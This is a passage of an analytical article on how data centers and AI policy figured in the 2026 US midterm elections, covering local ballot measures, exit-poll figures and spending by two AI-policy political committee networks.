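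These votes are better evidence than polls in two ways. Voters had to act, and they decided one question without also choosing a party. But residents usually get such measures onto the ballot where opposition is already organized, so the 41 places are not a representative sample of the country. Some measures also had little to do with AI, such as a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage that Talking Points Memo includes in its total.

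The exception was Harwood, a town of about 800 people in North Dakota, where a data center was already under way. Local leaders persuaded voters that restrictions would cut the town's revenue and discourage other development. Harwood is only one small town, but its vote is what the economic explanation predicts when people expect to gain from a project.

A ban on data centers would matter to safety advocates if it slowed the training of more powerful AI systems. A company that loses a site in one county can look for another in the next county or abroad, so local bans slow AI only if there are enough of them to make computing power scarce.

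### The November 2026 exit polls

News organizations shared one poll of the 2026 midterm elections, for which the research firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) gives a margin of error of ±0.6 points for the full sample. CNN, CBS and NBC all used SSRS's data in 2025, according to CBS News (2025), so when their 2026 figures agree, they probably come from the same interviews.

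Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* gives CNN's final results for people who voted for a Democratic House candidate. Nazzaro and Frazin give NBC's figures for all voters except the one on harm to society, which comes from a Bloomberg article, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| Answer | All voters (NBC) | Voters for Democratic House candidates (CNN) |
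|---|---|---|
| Would oppose a data center in their community | 76% | 88% |
| AI will do society more harm than good | Two-thirds | 65% |
| Data centers were crucial to their vote | 23% | Fewer than 30% |
| Data centers were a major factor in their vote | 33% | – |

The two figures for harm to society are hard to reconcile. If 65 percent of Democratic voters were negative about AI, Republican voters would have to be even more negative for the overall share to reach two-thirds, but other polls in 2026 found that Democrats were more negative. Networks revise exit polls for days after an election, so NBC's figure may be an early one that was somewhat too high.

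The figures for opposition to data centers are easier to reconcile. If Democrats won 55 percent of the vote, for example, about 61 percent of other voters must have opposed data centers for total opposition to reach 76 percent. CBS News reports that most self-identified Republicans opposed a data center in their area and still voted predominantly for Republicans.

CNN doesn't break down the Democratic voters' AI answers by income or education, the most useful comparison for testing the economic explanation. It reports that 96 percent of these voters thought the economic system favored the wealthy, but a belief that nearly all of them share can't explain why some cared more about data centers than others. Trish reports that 68 percent of Black voters called data centers a major or crucial factor, compared with 56 percent of all voters.

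The "crucial" question was about data centers, so none of these figures measures how many people voted on AI safety. Voters angry about their water supply and voters afraid of extinction could both have answered "crucial," and the reasons people gave in August suggest that the first group was larger.

### Whether data centers decided votes

According to Trish, about two-thirds of the people who called data centers a major or crucial factor were Democrats and one-third were Republicans. The same ratio could appear if the issue hadn't changed any votes, so we can't conclude from it that the issue won votes for Democrats.

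Suppose that 550 of 1,000 voters always vote Democratic and 450 always vote Republican. After the election, 28 percent of the Democrats and 17 percent of the Republicans call data centers crucial to their vote. That makes 154 Democrats and about 77 Republicans, or 23 percent of all voters, the same share as in NBC's poll. Two-thirds of them voted Democratic, but data centers did not change how any of them voted.

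Loyal Democrats had reason to call the issue crucial, because many had just heard their candidate campaign on it and it gave them one more complaint about Trump. People are also poor judges of why they did something, and may mention a reason they learned after making up their minds.

CNN let voters call as many issues crucial as they liked. Among Democratic voters, 62 percent called government corruption crucial, 59 percent the cost of living and 28 percent immigration enforcement. The share for data centers was close to that for immigration enforcement and far below the other two. When CNN asked people to choose the country's single most important issue, AI was not on the list.

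A voter whose top issue was AI had no obvious party to choose. In July 2026, 23 percent of adults agreed with Republicans on AI policy, 22 percent with Democrats and 51 percent with neither, according to Pew Research Center's *2026 midterms appendix additional charts* (2026). Even among people who voted Democratic in November, about half thought neither party could handle AI better.

Few people seem to have changed sides. The National Memo's *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave,' Voter Perceptions Of Both Parties Are Changing* (2026) puts the share of Republican voters who chose a Democrat at about 6 percent, compared with 5 percent in 2024. Many more Republicans than Democrats stayed home. Data centers could have contributed to that, but an exit poll can't show whether they did, because it covers only people who voted.

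The election results also have simpler explanations. CBS News (2026) described the election as clearly a referendum on Trump, with most voters objecting to his tariffs, immigration policy and the war with Iran. About four in ten voters wanted to express opposition to him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The Straits Times' *Spending binge by Musk, crypto and AI hit voter wall* notes that the president's party typically loses seats in midterm elections.

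In the August survey, people who opposed data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This makes it less likely that party loyalty alone explains the link. However, people who had already turned against Trump could then have turned against data centers because he was praising them.

The second comes from Economist/YouGov polls that compared people living within about a mile of a data center with the whole country. Between May and October, the share planning to vote Democratic rose from 54 to 61 percent among people living nearby and from 53 to 55 percent nationally. Subtracting the national change removes the effect of events that moved everyone equally, such as the war:

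(61 − 54) − (55 − 53) = 5 points

This is the right kind of comparison because it follows two groups over time, and one is much more exposed to data centers. But few people live that close to a data center. If each poll included 150 of them, the margin of error on their 7-point change would be about 11 points. The makeup of the group may also have changed between polls, as companies announced new sites and more people learned that they lived near a data center.

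Individual races are also hard to interpret. In Ohio, where the Democrat Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted for supporting data centers, CBS News (2026) found that opponents of data centers voted for Brown, but so did people who rated the economy badly. In Texas, Abbott lost even though he had changed his position. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause on permits was "in name only," so voters may have doubted his sincerity, or they may have voted on other issues.

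Interest groups explained the result in terms of their own causes. Nazzaro and Frazin quote the president of Climate Power, who thought data centers had defined affordability, and the president of the League of Conservation Voters, who credited anger over tax breaks in Ohio. Steinhauser attributed the same votes to fear of being replaced by AI.

### Money on both sides

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants one national framework in place of state laws, a position the industry favors (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Public First backs candidates who want stricter rules. Its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, 2026, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). The spending and results below are from NDTV Profit.

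| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Largest contest between them | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |

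So the supporters of stricter rules, unlike PauseAI, were not the poorer side. But neither network wants to stop AI development, and NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of the technology, funded mostly by technology money. Anthropic and Amodei complicate the economic explanation, since they profit from AI and still pay to elect supporters of stricter rules. They may believe that the technology is dangerous, or they may expect rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than its rivals can, and campaign finance records don't show which.

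Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First won 59 percent, but these figures mainly reflect how each group chose its candidates. Leading the Future supported many people in safe seats, some with little record on AI. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to WIRED's analysis, cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Public First had a similar advantage among Democrats. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First did better with Democrats than with Republicans, several of whom lost, as one would expect in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere.

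Both networks spent mainly on primaries, in which each party's voters choose its candidate. An analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Primary voters can't simply choose by party, so advertising may influence them more. But the ads weren't always about AI. Gold describes one for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, that referred only to promoting American technology investment and beating China. We can't infer what voters think of AI rules from a win for such a candidate.

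Bores's primary in June was the clearest test, because he had written New York's AI safety law and both networks treated the race as a contest over regulation. He lost, although Public First spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. Miller and colleagues blame his defeat on "Big Tech's coffers", which is hard to reconcile with those totals. A single primary in Manhattan, with its own candidates and local disputes, also can't show that Democratic voters reject AI rules.

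His defeat may also have hurt the winning side. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, later said he would not give again. In South Carolina, two committees close to the industry then spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Her loss doesn't show that the money hurt her, since Republicans without it lost too.

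Winning candidates do not always side with their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out in favor of state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. On the other side, Public First helped Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California win House seats. Both wrote major state AI laws, and their records make them more predictable.

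Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. That may be true of members who have to take a public position on a popular bill. But Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A donor who wants no new law therefore needs only 41 senators to agree, from either party.
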